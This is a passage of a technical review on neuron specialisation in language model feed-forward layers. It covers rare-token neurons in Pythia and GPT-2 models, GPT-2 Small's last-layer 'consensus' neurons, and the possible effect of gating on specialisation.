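If neurons specialise by input type, some should deal mainly with rare words, which a model sees too seldom to learn well. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of three Pythia and two GPT-2 models. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured how much the loss changed on rare tokens, meaning those below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding the very rarest. About 1% of the neurons had far more influence than those ranked below them. They found no such group for common tokens.

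Liu and colleagues then tested whether these rare-token neurons form a separate module or are distributed through the layer. The neurons tended to activate together. Across the five models, capturing 95% of the variation in their activations took 72% to 81% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random neurons. The researchers found no sign of a dedicated route through the attention layers, since attention to rare and common tokens was very similar (correlation 0.89) and removing the most influential attention head affected the neurons no more than removing a random one.

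To look for modules, Liu and colleagues built a network of rare-token neurons, with stronger links between neurons whose activations share more information. The network's modularity, which measures how well it splits into communities, was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, so they concluded that rare-token neurons are distributed rather than modular.

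The figures hardly support that conclusion. Modularity was higher for rare-token neurons in all five models. If the models were independent and higher and lower modularity were equally likely, this would happen by chance only once in 32 times. A non-significant difference in one model is also weak evidence that there is no difference.

A more basic problem is that the network contains only the rare-token neurons. Its modularity shows whether these neurons split into subgroups, not whether they form a module apart from the rest of the layer. Six neurons with equally strong links to each other have a modularity of 0, even though they could be a perfect module within the layer, while six neurons split into two separate triangles have a modularity of 0.5. Testing whether rare-token neurons form a module would require a network that includes the layer's other neurons.

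The evidence therefore supports some specialisation by input type, but it doesn't settle how separate the group is or show that each rare word has its own pathway. The 1% of neurons could affect all rare words in the same way, for instance by making the model's predictions more or less confident.

### A neuron that indicates a route

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a division by both input type and function in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens, each responding to a different sign of ordinary, predictable text. Another neuron, number 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words. Up to 19 others tend to be active at the same time. Four of these push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries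 such as the end of a paragraph.

The number of active consensus neurons predicts whether the layer is useful. The layer raised the probability of the actual next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2 points when all seven were. The effect changed from positive to negative between four and five active neurons.

Setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by less than 0.1%. Balogh therefore treats the neuron as an indicator of which of two routes is active, although it looks like a switch between them. The architecture leads to the same conclusion, because neurons in one layer all read the same input and cannot affect each other's activations at that position. This neuron is in the last layer, so no later feed-forward or attention layer can respond to it or compensate for its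 removal, and it affects the prediction only through its own write vector.

The size of a group's output is also a poor guide to its importance. Neuron 2123 and the four neurons that promote common words account for 54% of the length of the 20 neurons' output, but removing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. The ten neurons that suppress wrong candidates account for 23%, and removing them raises perplexity by 1.3%.

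Balogh's results on facts differ from those for Michael Jordan. Balogh used an attribution method to select the 20 most important neurons in the last layer for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's 20 were among the 27 neurons already described, and several neurons appeared in almost every list. The lists would probably differ much more if each fact had its own neurons in this layer. Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. Both studies can be right, because the layers that look up a fact come early and the last layer may only adjust a prediction from earlier layers.

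These results are limited evidence because they come from preprints by one author about a small ungated model, and nearly all the measurements used Wikipedia text. But an untrained copy of the model showed no comparable structure, which makes it more likely that the pattern in this layer is real.

The claim that only the last layer has this structure is weaker. Balogh ran an automatic search of the other layers for groups of neurons that are active on the same tokens. In the closest pair from any earlier layer, both neurons were active on 38% of the tokens where at least one was. Among the known neurons in the last layer, this overlap reaches 99.8%. But the same search found an overlap of only 12% in the last layer. It missed the known structure there, so it can't show that the other layers have none. Balogh predicts a similar structure in the final layer of deeper models but has not tested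 this.

### Does gating encourage specialisation?

The studies of athletes, rare words and GPT-2's last layer used ungated models, while the other three used gated ones. Some of the differences between their results may therefore come from the architecture.

A gate can make a neuron more selective. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and up vectors of most neurons are nearly orthogonal, yet often detect the same concept in different ways. They call this double checking. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. A gated neuron with these two read vectors can have a strongly positive activation for only a quarter of the directions in the plane, while a ReLU neuron is active for half of them. This should make it easier for a neuron to respond to one concept without responding to similar ones.

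Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let layers hold more features while only a few neurons matter on any one input, but they did not test this. In modular addition, Smithline and Mascioli found that gated neurons were less specialised by frequency than ungated ones. The maximum-margin theorem covers modular addition with squared activations and no gates, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

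Gated models also seem to place functions in different layers. Gerstner and Schütze found depletion neurons mainly in late layers, whereas previous work on GPT-2 found neurons with opposite read and write vectors mostly in earlier layers. But GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate.
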